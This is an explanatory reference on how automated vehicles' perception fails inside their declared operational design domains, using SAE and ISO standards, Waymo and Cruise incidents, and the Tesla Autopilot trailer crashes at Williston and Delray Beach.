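# Perception failures of automated vehicles inside their declared operating domains

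## Declared operating domains and how an automated vehicle perceives the road

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does part or all of the driving. Makers state the road types, speeds, light and weather for which they designed the software, and rarely claim that it can drive everywhere. Engineers call the stated conditions the operational design domain (ODD), or the declared domain. The declaration serves as a safety measure because a vehicle that stays inside its domain should be able to handle what it encounters there.

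Perception means detecting, classifying and tracking objects using sensor data. It can fail because the vehicle is used outside its declared domain, or within that domain when the software encounters a situation it cannot interpret. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what a declaration contains and how sensor signals lead to a decision to brake.

### Who must respond to a hazard

Most of the vocabulary comes from *J3016* (2021), in which the engineering association SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, a system that can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled human could. For perception failures, the most important contrast is between Level 2 and Level 4. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, and a human must watch the road and respond to hazards. At Level 4 the system must do all of this itself.

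SAE International illustrates the difference between Level 2 and Level 4 with the same fault in two cars. In stop-and-go traffic, a bad brake caliper pulls the car to the left whenever the brakes come on. In the Level 2 car, the driver notices the drift and corrects it or switches the system off. In the Level 4 car, the system detects the drift, corrects it and limps along until it reaches a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state for when the vehicle cannot or should not continue. The person in the Level 4 car is a passenger and does not need to notice the fault.

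Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system. *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021), from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), states that the car maintains its speed and lane position while the driver keeps "primary responsibility" for spotting obstacles and the adverse manoeuvres of other vehicles. Under SAE International's definition, a Level 2 feature has only a limited ability to detect and respond to events, and the driver supervises because the feature cannot recognise some of them. A Level 2 car that misses an object may therefore be working as its maker intended.

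At Level 3, which lies between the two, the system does all the driving, but a human must take over when prompted. The term automated driving system (ADS) covers Levels 3 to 5.

The manufacturer assigns a system's automation level, and SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could verify it. A Level 4 design that needs a human supervisor during road tests is still Level 4, and a system does not drop a level because it performs badly. The level specifies who is responsible for noticing a hazard, but not how reliably the software notices one.

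### What a declared domain contains

SAE International defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function". These include limits on weather, place and time of day, and any road or traffic features that must be present or absent, such as visible lane lines. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A system has one ODD, however many conditions make it up, and it operates as designed only when all of them hold. SAE International notes that a maker may also consider revenue or risk management when setting these limits.

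The term is about a decade old. The first version of SAE International's standard, issued in January 2014, used the phrase "driving modes", which SAE later dropped because it left out many of the relevant conditions. In a footnote to its *Vehicle Automation Report* on an Uber test vehicle, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, credits the concept to the first *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, which the US Department of Transportation published in September 2016. In that policy, NHTSA asked manufacturers to voluntarily define and document road types, geographic area, speed range, environmental conditions such as weather and daylight, and any other constraints.

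The Department replaced the policy a year later, according to IT Law Wiki's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, but California's regulations still define the ODD in almost the same words, with the same five items. In 2023 the International Organization for Standardization added rules for writing down a domain, in *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*.

A declared operating domain can be very wide. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in a number of American cities, describes its Californian domain in *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026). The domain includes freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at all speed limits and all times of day and night. It also includes all rain and fog, though the system tends to drive more slowly as conditions thicken. Apart from the edge of the map, the only firm exclusion is driverless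 operation when there is widespread snow or ice on the road. After the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) enlarged the map in November 2025, it covered the entire San Francisco Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border, as CBS News reported in *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

Within these outer limits, Waymo reserves the right to restrict some or all of its cars further from day to day, at certain hours, around certain road features or in certain weather. Waymo designed the system to be capable of reaching a minimal risk condition if a car meets conditions outside the limits in force. A car may therefore be operating under limits that are tighter than the declared ones and that the public cannot see.

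Waymo's list does not specify what may be standing or moving on the road, so it neither includes nor excludes lane closures, police officers directing traffic or a mattress in the carriageway. In its 2016 policy, by contrast, NHTSA counted emergency vehicles and temporary construction zones among the "unspecified events" that could occur inside a domain, and it expected the system to detect and respond to them. On that view, the domain determines which situations the perception software must be ready for but does not prevent them from occurring.

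On November 11, 2026, the California DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The department said the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo then paused commercial freeway rides in all its markets. Freeways were a declared road type, and the cars had trouble with temporary conditions on them. The DMV restricted the road type, which is easy to name in a permit. City streets, which also have construction zones, stayed in the domain.

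### Limits the software enforces and limits left to people

SAE International describes every Level 3 and Level 4 feature as designed to monitor its own domain limits and to prevent operation outside them. It does not expect this of Level 1 and Level 2 features. A manual may tell the driver to use a steering feature only on motorways, but if the software does not check the road type, the feature will still switch on in a village street. NHTSA wanted owner's manuals to describe the domain in plain language even for highly automated vehicles. It also wanted a vehicle outside its domain to move to a minimal risk condition and tell the occupants that it was doing so.

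One vehicle can have both sorts of limit. Uber's 2018 test cars in Tempe, Arizona, had a maximum speed of 45 miles per hour and could run on urban and rural roads but not highways, at any hour, in most weather except heavy rain and snow. The software enforced the geographical limit. An operator could engage the system only on a route that Uber had mapped in detail, and during the drive the software kept matching curbs, markings and buildings against the map to confirm the car's position. If the destination lay beyond the map, the system warned the operator early and handed back control before the car reached the edge. The software did not enforce the weather limit, and the NTSB records that the operator was responsible for observing it.

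Part of the reason is that software can enforce only what it can measure. It can easily check a vehicle's position on a map, but detecting "heavy" rain requires a sensor and a threshold that someone has to choose. Another difficulty, which SAE International acknowledges, is that some conditions change quickly, and a brief change need not count as leaving the domain. In its example, a Level 3 system that requires clear lane lines meets a short stretch where they have worn away. The system continues, guided by its map or the car in front, until the lines return. When they disappear again for longer, it asks the human to take over. Because the system itself decides when the domain has ended, it can enforce the limit only as reliably as it perceives the conditions.

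### From sensor returns to braking

The Uber car that the NTSB describes uses the classical design for perception, a chain of separate stages. Suppose the car is travelling at 45 miles per hour, about 20 metres per second, and a cyclist is riding 60 metres ahead in the same lane at 5 metres per second.

Three kinds of sensor pick up the cyclist. Lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times their return, producing a cloud of points that shows the shape and distance of objects. The round trip takes 0.4 millionths of a second for an object 60 metres away. Uber's car had one lidar on its roof, which covered 360 degrees to a range of over 100 metres. Radar works the same way with radio waves, and it can also estimate speed from the shift in their frequency. The car had eight radars, which alternated between a narrow scan out to 180 metres and a wider one out to 65. The car also had ten cameras,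 and the software could read traffic lights only from their images.

*Detection* finds separate objects in these points and pixels and gives each one a position and a rough size. *Classification* labels each object. Uber's software had labels for vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists, and an "other" label for unknown objects, and it combined the three sensor types to choose among them. *Tracking* links detections over time so that the software can calculate each object's heading and velocity and keep a history of its positions. In practice, classification and tracking run side by side, and both results go to the next stage.

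*Path prediction* estimates where the object will go. In Uber's design, this depended heavily on the object's label. The software assigned a bicycle in a travel lane the goal of moving along that lane with the traffic, then combined the goal with the tracking history to generate several possible trajectories. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated its current position as fixed. A classification error could therefore make the predicted path wrong even when the measured position was correct.

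*Planning* compares the predicted paths with the car's own. Since the cyclist's path lies in the car's lane, the planner slows the car or moves it over. *Braking* carries out the plan. Uber capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, and relied on the human operator for harder braking because it worried that false alarms would otherwise set off violent manoeuvres.

The car closes on the cyclist at v = 15 metres per second, and the constant braking needed to match speeds within a distance d is v²/2d. From 60 metres away, that is a gentle 1.9 metres per second squared, and it reaches the cap of 7 at d = 16 metres. The car covers the distance between those points in just under three seconds, so the chain has at most that long to determine what the object is and where it is going, less the time the brakes take to build up force. If the software corrects a wrong label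 after half a second, the car can still brake in time, but not if the error lasts three seconds.

Developers of staged systems usually train neural networks for detection and classification on large sets of human-labelled sensor data. Tracking has traditionally relied on hand-written statistical filters. Prediction began with rules, such as assigning a goal to each label, and has moved towards learned models. Planning tends to combine rules and learned models, while brake control still uses conventional engineering. Unfamiliar objects cause the most trouble in the learned stages, because it is hard to foresee how a network will behave on things unlike its training data.

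Newer designs merge the stages. An end-to-end system is a single network, or several trained together, that takes in sensor data and puts out a path or driving commands. It is trained largely on recordings of driving. Tesla moved its Full Self-Driving software, a Level 2 system, in this direction with version 12 in 2024. In late 2025, Waymo described an intermediate design, in which a large model is trained as a whole but still produces explicit objects and road features, and a separate check is run on the path it proposes. Merging the stages makes failures harder to investigate. When the stages are separate, investigators can see from the logs that the car detected an object and then mislabelled it, but a network that goes straight from images to steering may leave no label to inspect.

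### The long tail

SAE International gives an example of how such a chain can fail. A Level 4 vehicle detects an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over, and it stops. A remote assistant, a person who advises the vehicle from a distance without driving it, looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The sensors worked and the stop was cautious, but the system failed to identify the object as harmless. This could happen with the road, speed, light and weather all within the declared operating domain.

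Bags, loose tarpaulins, escaped horses and sofas that have fallen off trailers are all uncommon on the road. Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. If there were 10,000 such kinds and a car met each of them once in ten million miles, no single kind would seem worth much of an engineer's time, yet the car would meet one of them about every thousand miles. Waymo told CBS News that it provides more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County. At that rate, and assuming five miles a ride, its fleet there would meet these situations about 5,000 times a month.

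Developers cannot list rare situations in advance, but they can list the ordinary demands of driving. The 2016 policy included 28 of these demands, adapted from work at California PATH, a research programme at the University of California, Berkeley. They include merging, car-following and obeying a construction worker with a stop sign. The PATH researchers described their own list of abilities as "necessary, but by no means sufficient" for operation on public roads.

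## How to tell a domain violation from novelty inside the domain

In NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a company reporting a crash of an automated vehicle answers the question "Within ODD?" with yes, no or unknown. The answer covers the time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ends. The company judges this itself and may claim that its answer is confidential business information, in which case the public file shows only a redaction. NHTSA warns that the reports may be incomplete or unverified.

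An accurate "yes" does not explain why the software failed. The car may have met something its developer had never thought of, or something the developer had known about for years. The sections that follow therefore ask the same three questions about every crash. This test is the reference's own way of sorting crashes. No regulator or standards body uses this exact test, although several of its ideas come from published standards.

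### Three questions for each crash

1. Had anyone declared a domain before the crash, who was it, and did anything enforce its limits?
2. Did the scene meet every declared condition when the failure happened?
3. If it did, did the developer know, or could it easily have known, that the system did not handle this situation?

If the scene broke a declared condition, the failure is a domain violation. If every condition held and the developer knew of the weakness or could easily have known, it is a known limitation. Otherwise, it is in-domain novelty, meaning the situation was absent or very rare in the material used to build and train the system. A situation that drivers meet every week cannot be novelty, because the developer could easily have found out how the system handles it.

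It matters who declared the domain because several parties can write one. ISO 34503, the standard for writing down a domain, gives the example of a city council that specifies one for a transport service it wants to buy (ISO, 2023). A manufacturer writes one to convey what its system can do. ISO also separates the domain of the system from the *target operational domain*, the real conditions at the place of deployment, and from the *current operational domain*, the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. The test compares the current conditions with the declaration that the manufacturer or operator had in force that day, not with a city's specification.

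Enforcement does not change the answer to the second question. In ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, ISO (2022) classes it as direct misuse when a driver activates a system outside the domain in the user manual, whether or not the car has a location check to prevent this. Enforcement does affect how much protection the declaration gave. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* (2020) presents the domain as a way to confine the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe, on the condition that the developer ensures the system will not leave the domain. Koopman and Widen (2024) make a similar point in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. They observe that a pilot is expected to stay out of extreme weather, but a vehicle without a driver has nobody to do this, so enforcing the limits has to be part of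 what "safe" means.

ISO notes that a weakness can be known or unknown "at a given point in the system lifecycle", so the same situation can be novel in one crash and a known limitation in the next. Koopman and Widen mention a series of at least 14 crashes into emergency response vehicles, with 15 injuries and one death. The limitation may have been unknown at the first crash, but it was known by the fourteenth.

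"Could easily have known" is the least precise part of the test. Manuals, engineers' records and earlier crashes are good evidence, and so are public lists. *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) lists things a developer should consider when validating a vehicle, including funeral processions, farm equipment, cargo spills and low-flying aircraft. But an entry on a list shows only that someone had thought of the category, and the developer might still have had no easy way to learn how its software would respond. A tractor is a stronger case for a known limitation than a low-flying aircraft, because a company can drive a tractor around a test track in an afternoon but would struggle to stage the aircraft.

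### Declared and undeclared attributes

In-domain novelty is possible at all because a declaration restricts only a few attributes of a scene, while perception depends on many more. Let *a* stand for the attributes that the declaration covers, such as road type, speed, light and weather. Let *z* stand for everything else that affects what the sensors return and how the software interprets it: a person's pose, the load on a lorry, two ordinary objects in an odd combination. The declaration defines a set *D* of permitted values, and the vehicle is inside its domain whenever

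*a* ∈ *D*.

The condition does not contain *z*. Suppose *e*(*a*, *z*) is the probability that the software misperceives a scene with those attributes, and *p*(*a*, *z* | *a* ∈ *D*) is how often such scenes occur inside the domain. The average rate of misperception inside the domain is then

*R*(*D*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *z* | *a* ∈ *D*) · *e*(*a*, *z*),

where the sum runs over all permitted *a* and all *z*. A stricter declaration removes some values of *a* from the sum. Every *z* that can occur together with the remaining values stays in it, including those that the training data never contained.

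In the earlier example, a cyclist rides ahead of a car travelling at 45 miles per hour on a dry city street in daylight. If the cyclist carries a ladder over one shoulder, tows a large dog in a trailer, or falls and lies in the lane, the lidar and cameras record a quite different shape. The road, speed, light and weather stay the same, so *a* does not change.

Testing every combination of attributes cannot close the gap, because there are too many. Four declared attributes with ten values each give 10,000 combinations, which a simulator can run in full, but thirty undeclared attributes that are simply present or absent give more than a billion combinations for each of those 10,000. Most of these don't need a separate test, since a network that has learned from cyclists in red and blue jackets will normally recognise one in green. The problem is attributes that hardly varied in training. Koopman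 and Widen give the example of a training set with too few people in yellow clothing, after which the software might fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a worker, or even as a person. Nobody would write clothing colour into a declared domain, so the developer would have no reason to notice the gap in the training data until the software failed.

The argument is limited because *a* and *z* are not independent. Confining a car to motorways removes most pedestrians, prams and pavement cafés along with the side streets, which is a large part of why makers began with motorways. A narrow domain therefore lowers the number of strange things a car will meet, but the car can still meet a stranded motorist, a sofa in the carriageway or a road crew. Waymo had this kind of trouble with construction zones on Californian freeways.

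A maker is unlikely to eliminate everything unusual by declaring more attributes and so moving them from *z* to *a*. Koopman and Fratrik say of their own list that any such list is unlikely to be complete. Somebody must also test each added attribute, and the vehicle must be able to measure it on the road. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* discusses a description that breaks atmospheric conditions down into temperature, visibility, wind, cloud, precipitation and other things that obscure the view, each in detail. It cautions that developers need to think carefully about whether this much detail is appropriate.

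### What the two standards cover

ISO 34503 organises domain attributes as a tree with three main branches. *Scenery elements* are fixed in place: zones, lanes, road edges and surfaces, junctions, bridges and temporary structures. *Environmental conditions* cover weather, particles in the air, illumination and connectivity. *Dynamic elements* are the other road users and the vehicle itself. Manufacturers define the domain with statements that include, exclude or conditionally permit attributes, and they are supposed to state the boundaries objectively.

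The tree covers much more than road, speed, light and weather, so a careful maker can put some of what would otherwise be *z* into *a*. But the maker can declare mostly classes, and a domain that includes pedestrians also includes a pedestrian on crutches who is carrying a mattress. ISO acknowledges that, in practice, no definition will cover "all attributes or occurrences" in the place where the vehicle drives. It therefore calls for an objective boundary and a fallback manoeuvre when the vehicle leaves its domain.

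That remedy works for rain but not for the mattress, because no declared condition has changed, so the vehicle is still inside its domain and nothing triggers the fallback. ISO 34503 also sets no requirements for monitoring the declared attributes, so a manufacturer can comply fully and still build a vehicle that cannot detect when it leaves its domain.

Tests built from the declared attributes can also miss undeclared ones. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) pairs the layers of a declared domain with a catalogue of 21 driving behaviours and derives a family of test scenarios, with pass and fail criteria, from each pairing. As a next step, it proposes sorting recorded fleet driving by layer and behaviour to measure coverage. This is a sensible way to find untested combinations, such as merging in fog. But full coverage would mean only that each listed behaviour had occurred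 under each listed condition. An undeclared attribute would enter the tests only if an engineer had already thought to make it a parameter.

ISO 21448, usually called SOTIF (for "safety of the intended functionality"), starts from failures instead of conditions. It covers cars that are dangerous although nothing in them is broken. The older ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a software bug, and assumes that a car is safe if it does what its designers intended.

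A *functional insufficiency* is a weakness in the specification, which may be incomplete, or in technical performance, such as a sensor's limited range. It leads to hazardous behaviour only when a *triggering condition*, a specific feature of a scene, activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The insufficiency is inaccurate classification, and the triggering condition is the features of the sign and its surroundings that caused the mistake. In the notation above, a triggering condition can be a value of *a*, such as heavy rain, or a value of *z*.

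ISO then sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The uncommon road sign is ISO's example, and the others here are illustrations.

| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | A cyclist ahead, whom the car detects and follows | A cyclist in carnival costume, whom the car detects although nobody ever tested this |
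| Hazardous | An uncommon road sign that is missing from the specification | A load on a bicycle that makes the software lose track of the rider, which nobody has tried |

Developers are meant to fix or restrict the known hazardous scenarios, and to search for unknown ones through simulation, track tests and long drives on public roads. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes the aim as making the unknown hazardous area as small as possible, then judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO does not set numerical limits, such as how many hazardous scenarios may remain or how often they may occur. It suggests 16 methods for evaluating the risk and lets the developer choose.

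On ISO's grid, in-domain novelty belongs in the unknown hazardous area, but a known limitation can fall in either hazardous area. A problem stays "unknown" on the grid if the developer never looks for it, but it still counts as a known limitation under the three-question test if looking would have been easy. The grid also covers situations outside the domain, because ISO requires developers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, including drivers switching a system on where they should not.

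ISO 21448 thus covers the gap that ISO 34503 leaves, at least on paper. Koopman and Widen doubt that it works in practice for vehicles without drivers. They argue that developers who follow it assume they can find and deal with enough scenarios before release to reduce the risk to a reasonable level, which may be impossible if the remaining hazards form a long tail. They acknowledge that the standard allows for improvement after release, but developers still assume that the risk is acceptable on the first day. Whether that assumption is fair depends on how quickly fleets stop encountering new situations, which has to be measured with fleet data.

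### Redrawing the domain after a crash

A maker could defeat this distinction by redefining its domain after a crash. For example, if a car hits someone crossing in the middle of a block, the maker could announce that its domain excludes pedestrians away from crosswalks, which would turn the crash into a domain violation. If the maker did this after every crash, no failure would count as inside the domain.

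The test for a domain violation uses the declaration in force at the time of the crash, so exclusions the maker adds later do not affect the result. A maker can legitimately narrow the domain in response to a problem, and ISO 21448 includes functional restrictions among its measures for improving safety, but the new restriction protects people only on later journeys.

The harder case is when the maker writes the exclusion into its documents before deploying any cars. An exclusion helps only if the vehicle or a human can tell, by observation or from a map, that it applies in time to act. From 45 miles per hour, a car braking at Uber's cap of 7 metres per second squared needs 29 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out from between parked vans 25 metres ahead, the car has left its declared domain and cannot stop in time. Even with more distance, the exclusion doesn't help, because the software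 can recognise that the domain has ended only by detecting the pedestrian, and it should brake for a detected pedestrian anyway.

Such an exclusion would also not match the streets where the cars drive. Koopman and Fratrik list mid-block crossing as common human rule-breaking, along with speeding and distracted walking, and they separately list children and impaired adults as people who are unable to follow rules. A maker that followed the exclusion would have to keep its cars off nearly every city street. In the terms of ISO 34503, the deployment area would contain conditions outside the system's domain. ISO requires appropriate measures against the resulting risk, and documenting the condition is not such a measure.

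Defenders of declared domains can fairly reply that many exclusions are very different from this one. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system for German motorways, is an example. *Operational Design Domains in Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) reported that, as of April 2024, drivers could activate it only on an Autobahn with at least two lanes, in heavy traffic, at up to 60 kilometres per hour, with visible lane markings and no tunnel. In heavy rain, the system prompted the driver to take over. A map contains the road type, the number of lanes and the tunnels. The car measures its own speed, and its sensors can detect traffic, lane markings and rain. At 60 kilometres per hour, a tunnel two kilometres ahead is two minutes away, which is enough time for a handover. When a maker enforces such limits, it removes hazards, and a crash after someone has defeated the check is a domain violation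 in the full sense.

The reply works for conditions that a map contains or that build up slowly, but it weakens as the warning time shrinks. Koopman and Widen mention a sudden torrent of rain on a day with a sunny forecast, which the maker foresaw and excluded but which arrives too fast for an orderly exit. A map can include road works that the authorities have planned and announced, but the car depends on its own perception to detect cones that a crew put out ten minutes ago. The California DMV's freeway ban on Waymo replaced a limit that the cars would have had to recognise, road works, with one that they could look up, but it also excluded every stretch of freeway without road works.

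Humans can also notice domain violations if that is their job, as it was for Uber's operators with the weather, and if they are doing it. Koopman and Widen point out that relying on drivers has not stopped one driving automation system from crashing with stopped and crossing vehicles, even though its manufacturer maintains that drivers are meant to avoid those situations. They propose removing the phrase about a given environment from the definition of a safety case, so that a manufacturer would have to argue for acceptable safety wherever the vehicle ends up. The manufacturer could still assign a human to enforce the limits, but it would have to state and defend that choice.

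If somebody declared an exclusion in time but nobody could have noticed in time that it applied, the failure still counts as a domain violation under the second question. The answer to the first question keeps that verdict from being misleading, because it records that nothing enforced the limit or could have enforced it.

### Several failures in one crash

A crash is often a sequence of failures, which can be classified differently. ISO 21448 gives the example of a Level 2 highway system that steers wrongly in certain scenes because of a weakness in its sensing, and whose driver-monitoring camera has a separate weakness. Harm requires that the driver is inattentive, that one triggering condition causes the steering error, and that a different one prevents the camera from detecting the inattention. In such a crash, the steering error would be novelty if it came from a road layout that nobody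 had tried. The camera failure would be a known limitation if sunglasses caused it and the developer had seen this in its own trials.

The Cruise crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows why the parts of an event need to be judged separately. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) draws on the investigators' reports, which found no hardware or software fault. The driverless car sped up towards a crosswalk while a pedestrian was in its lane. Another car then struck her in the next lane and threw her into the path of the driverless car, which hit her. It stopped, then moved off again with her underneath. Pedestrians in crosswalks are ordinary in city driving. A person thrown from a neighbouring lane is rare, and Cruise staff called the demand to track someone through such an impact "unrealistic". But a developer can foresee that someone may be trapped under the car after any collision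 with a pedestrian, however unusual the events that led up to it.

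## Tesla Autopilot and crossing trailers: use on roads it was not designed for

In 2016 and again in 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida drove under the side of a trailer crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Both roads had junctions and driveways where vehicles could cross. Tesla intended Autopilot for motorways, which have no such crossings. By the three-question test, the second crash was a plain domain violation. The first is harder to classify because Tesla had described the domain in more than one way.

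### Williston, May 7, 2016

At 4:36 on a clear, dry Saturday afternoon, a 2015 Model S was travelling east on US-27A near Williston at 74 miles per hour, 9 over the speed limit. US-27A is a four-lane highway with a grass median. An articulated lorry coming the other way turned left across the eastbound lanes towards a side road. The car hit the right side of the trailer and went underneath, and the impact sheared off the car's roof. The car lost so little speed that its airbags did not deploy until it struck a utility pole 8.4 seconds later.

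In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the NTSB reconstructed the drive from the car's data. The trip lasted 41 minutes, with Autopilot on for 37 of them. During those 37 minutes, the steering wheel sensor registered the driver's hands seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, and the longest gap between detections was nearly six minutes. The car displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and followed it with a chime six times. Each time, the driver responded before the second, louder chime.

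The driver's last recorded action was raising the set speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. He did not steer or brake after that. For the final 95 seconds the cruise control was not following another vehicle, and the car held its speed until the impact.

The truck driver had failed to yield, and the Florida Highway Patrol cited him for it. But there was time to react. The road crests 1,132 feet before the junction, which gave both drivers a clear view for up to 10.4 seconds, and in NHTSA's separate reconstruction the truck was visible for at least seven. At 74 miles per hour, a car covers about 230 metres in seven seconds. Autopilot's cruise control could brake at up to 0.5 g, which would have stopped the car in about 112 metres, so its ordinary braking would have been enough if the system had recognised the truck early.

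The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It found that Autopilot's design contributed to the crash by letting the driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

### Delray Beach, March 1, 2019

The second crash happened at 6:17 a.m. on US 441, which also has two lanes each way and an earthen median. A lorry came out of a farm's private driveway, slowed at the stop sign without fully stopping, and started across the southbound lanes at about 11 miles per hour. According to the NTSB's summary, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, a 2018 Model 3 hit the left side of the trailer just behind its midpoint at 69 miles per hour. The speed limit was 55 (Claims Journal,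 2019). The trailer tore off this car's roof too, and the car coasted another 1,680 feet.

Here the driver had been using Autopilot for only a few seconds. AP's *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash* gives the timings from the final report:

| Time before impact | Event | Distance from the trailer at 69 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3 s | Driver switches on cruise control | 380 m |
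| 9.9 s | Driver switches on Autosteer | 305 m |
| 7.7 s | Last moment at which the car detects pressure on the wheel | 240 m |
| 0 s | Impact, with no braking by car or driver | 0 m |

There was less time to react than at Williston. If about 14 metres of tractor and trailer had passed through the car's lane at 11 miles per hour before the impact, the cab entered that lane roughly three seconds earlier, when the car was about 90 metres away. Stopping from 69 miles per hour at 0.7 g takes about 70 metres, so hard braking could have prevented the collision only if it began within a second of the cab entering the lane.

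The NTSB again blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on automation. Judging from the timings alone, the case for overreliance is weaker than at Williston, because this driver had the system on for about ten seconds, compared with 37 minutes there. The board also went further than in 2017, listing as contributing factors that Tesla had not confined Autopilot to its design conditions and that NHTSA had not developed a way of checking that manufacturers set such limits.

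### Why the camera and radar produced no braking

The Model S at Williston had one forward-facing camera for Autopilot and one forward radar. The camera fed the EyeQ3, a chip from the Israeli company Mobileye, whose software identified vehicles. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the closing report of its investigation PE16-007, explains that the software relied on a large set of images of vehicles from behind. That set did not include the sides of trailers as targets. Automatic emergency braking also required both the camera and the radar to detect something to brake for.

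The radar also had difficulty distinguishing a crossing lorry from fixed objects, as the speeds at Delray Beach show. Radar measures how fast the distance to an object is shrinking. At 31 metres per second, the Model 3 closes on a fixed object ahead at about that speed, but on a car ahead doing 60 miles per hour at only 4 metres per second. A crossing lorry moves almost entirely sideways. When it is 100 metres ahead and 10 metres to one side, its 11 miles per hour adds only about 0.5 metres per second to the closing speed, so the radar can barely distinguish it from a road sign or a bridge.

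Automotive radars of that period also measured height poorly, so they could not easily tell a bridge over the road from an object on it. A high trailer makes this harder. At Williston, the trailer's lower edge was just above the car's bonnet, with open road visible beneath it and sky above. Engineers could not make the car brake for every such radar return, because it would then have braked hard under gantries and bridges at motorway speed, with traffic close behind.

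The camera could confirm a stopped car by recognising the back of a vehicle, but it could not match a broadside trailer to anything. The cruise control could also brake for objects that the camera detected but could not classify. This required the radar to detect them too, and the log contains no such event.

Other carmakers' systems had the same limitation. NHTSA ran track tests on a Model S and a Mercedes C300, and both avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to an artificial vehicle that crossed or turned in front of it. None of the dozen carmakers the agency surveyed had designed its automatic braking for crossing vehicles up to the 2016 model year. An industry research project had found in 2011 that systems usually recognised a crossing target very late or not at all, partly because it spent little time in the sensors' field of view. The project advised against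 expecting the feature soon, because making the brakes more responsive to crossing traffic risked more false activations.

#### What investigators found and what Tesla said

NHTSA's track tests are the best evidence about the Williston car's limits, because the agency ran them itself. The car's log is less independent because only Tesla had the software to read it, and the NTSB concluded that nobody could verify such data without the manufacturer. The log contains no record that the system identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. The camera images on the car's memory card came from an earlier, unrelated event, so they don't show what the camera captured before the crash.

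Tesla offered more specific explanations. In a June 2016 blog post, it attributed the failure to the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that the radar tunes out what looks like an overhead road sign, to avoid false braking. Musk's explanation is physically plausible, but neither agency's report confirms that the radar filtered out the trailer that day. A witness told investigators that sun glare was not a problem, and the sun was behind the car. A pale trailer can still be hard to pick out against a pale sky without glare, so the blog post's explanation is possible but untested.

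The NTSB's account of what the vision system did in the Delray Beach crash comes entirely from Tesla. The system "did not consistently detect and track the truck as an object or threat", according to the report quoted by AP. Tesla also told the board that it had not designed the Model 3's collision warning and emergency braking to act on crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speeds.

#### Two generations of hardware

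Tesla had dropped Mobileye by the time it built the Model 3, which had eight cameras, a forward radar and Tesla's own vision software. At Williston the log contains no trace of the truck, while at Delray Beach the phrase "not consistently" suggests that the software detected the truck some of the time. The earlier system failed at detection or classification, and the later one seems to have failed to track the truck steadily.

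Even with more cameras and new software, the improvement did not help the driver. The planner could do little with an intermittent track, and even a perfect track might not have triggered the emergency braking, which was designed for traffic moving in the car's own direction rather than crossing traffic.

### Whether the roads were inside the domain

In the Model S manual, Tesla described Autosteer as intended for use "only on highways and limited-access roads", but a passage on restricted roads narrowed this to freeways and highways with entry and exit ramps. US-27A has junctions, shops and private driveways, so it does not fit the narrower description, though it arguably fits the broader one. Christopher Hart, a member of the NTSB, called the warning ambiguous in a concurring statement because US-27A "is arguably a highway".

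Tesla gave a third description when it told NHTSA that Autosteer was for highways with a centre divider and clear lane markings. US-27A had both at the crash site. The car's software similarly classed roads with a divider as "preferred", and on US-27A it would have accepted a set speed of up to 90 miles per hour. On State Road 24, an undivided two-lane road that the driver had used earlier in the trip, it only capped the car's speed at 5 miles per hour above the speed limit.

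The NTSB read Tesla's declared operating domain narrowly and found that the driver could use Autopilot on roads for which Tesla had not intended it. On that reading, the Williston crash was a domain violation. On a looser reading, the road met every declared condition and the crash resulted from a known limitation, since carmakers and researchers had known for years that these systems did not handle crossing traffic. The situation was not novel on either reading, because lorries cross rural highways every day.

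The Delray Beach crash was more clearly a domain violation. The NTSB's final report found that Tesla had not designed Autopilot for areas with cross traffic, and Tesla's manuals restricted it to limited-access highways without cross traffic. However, a farm driveway opened directly onto US 441.

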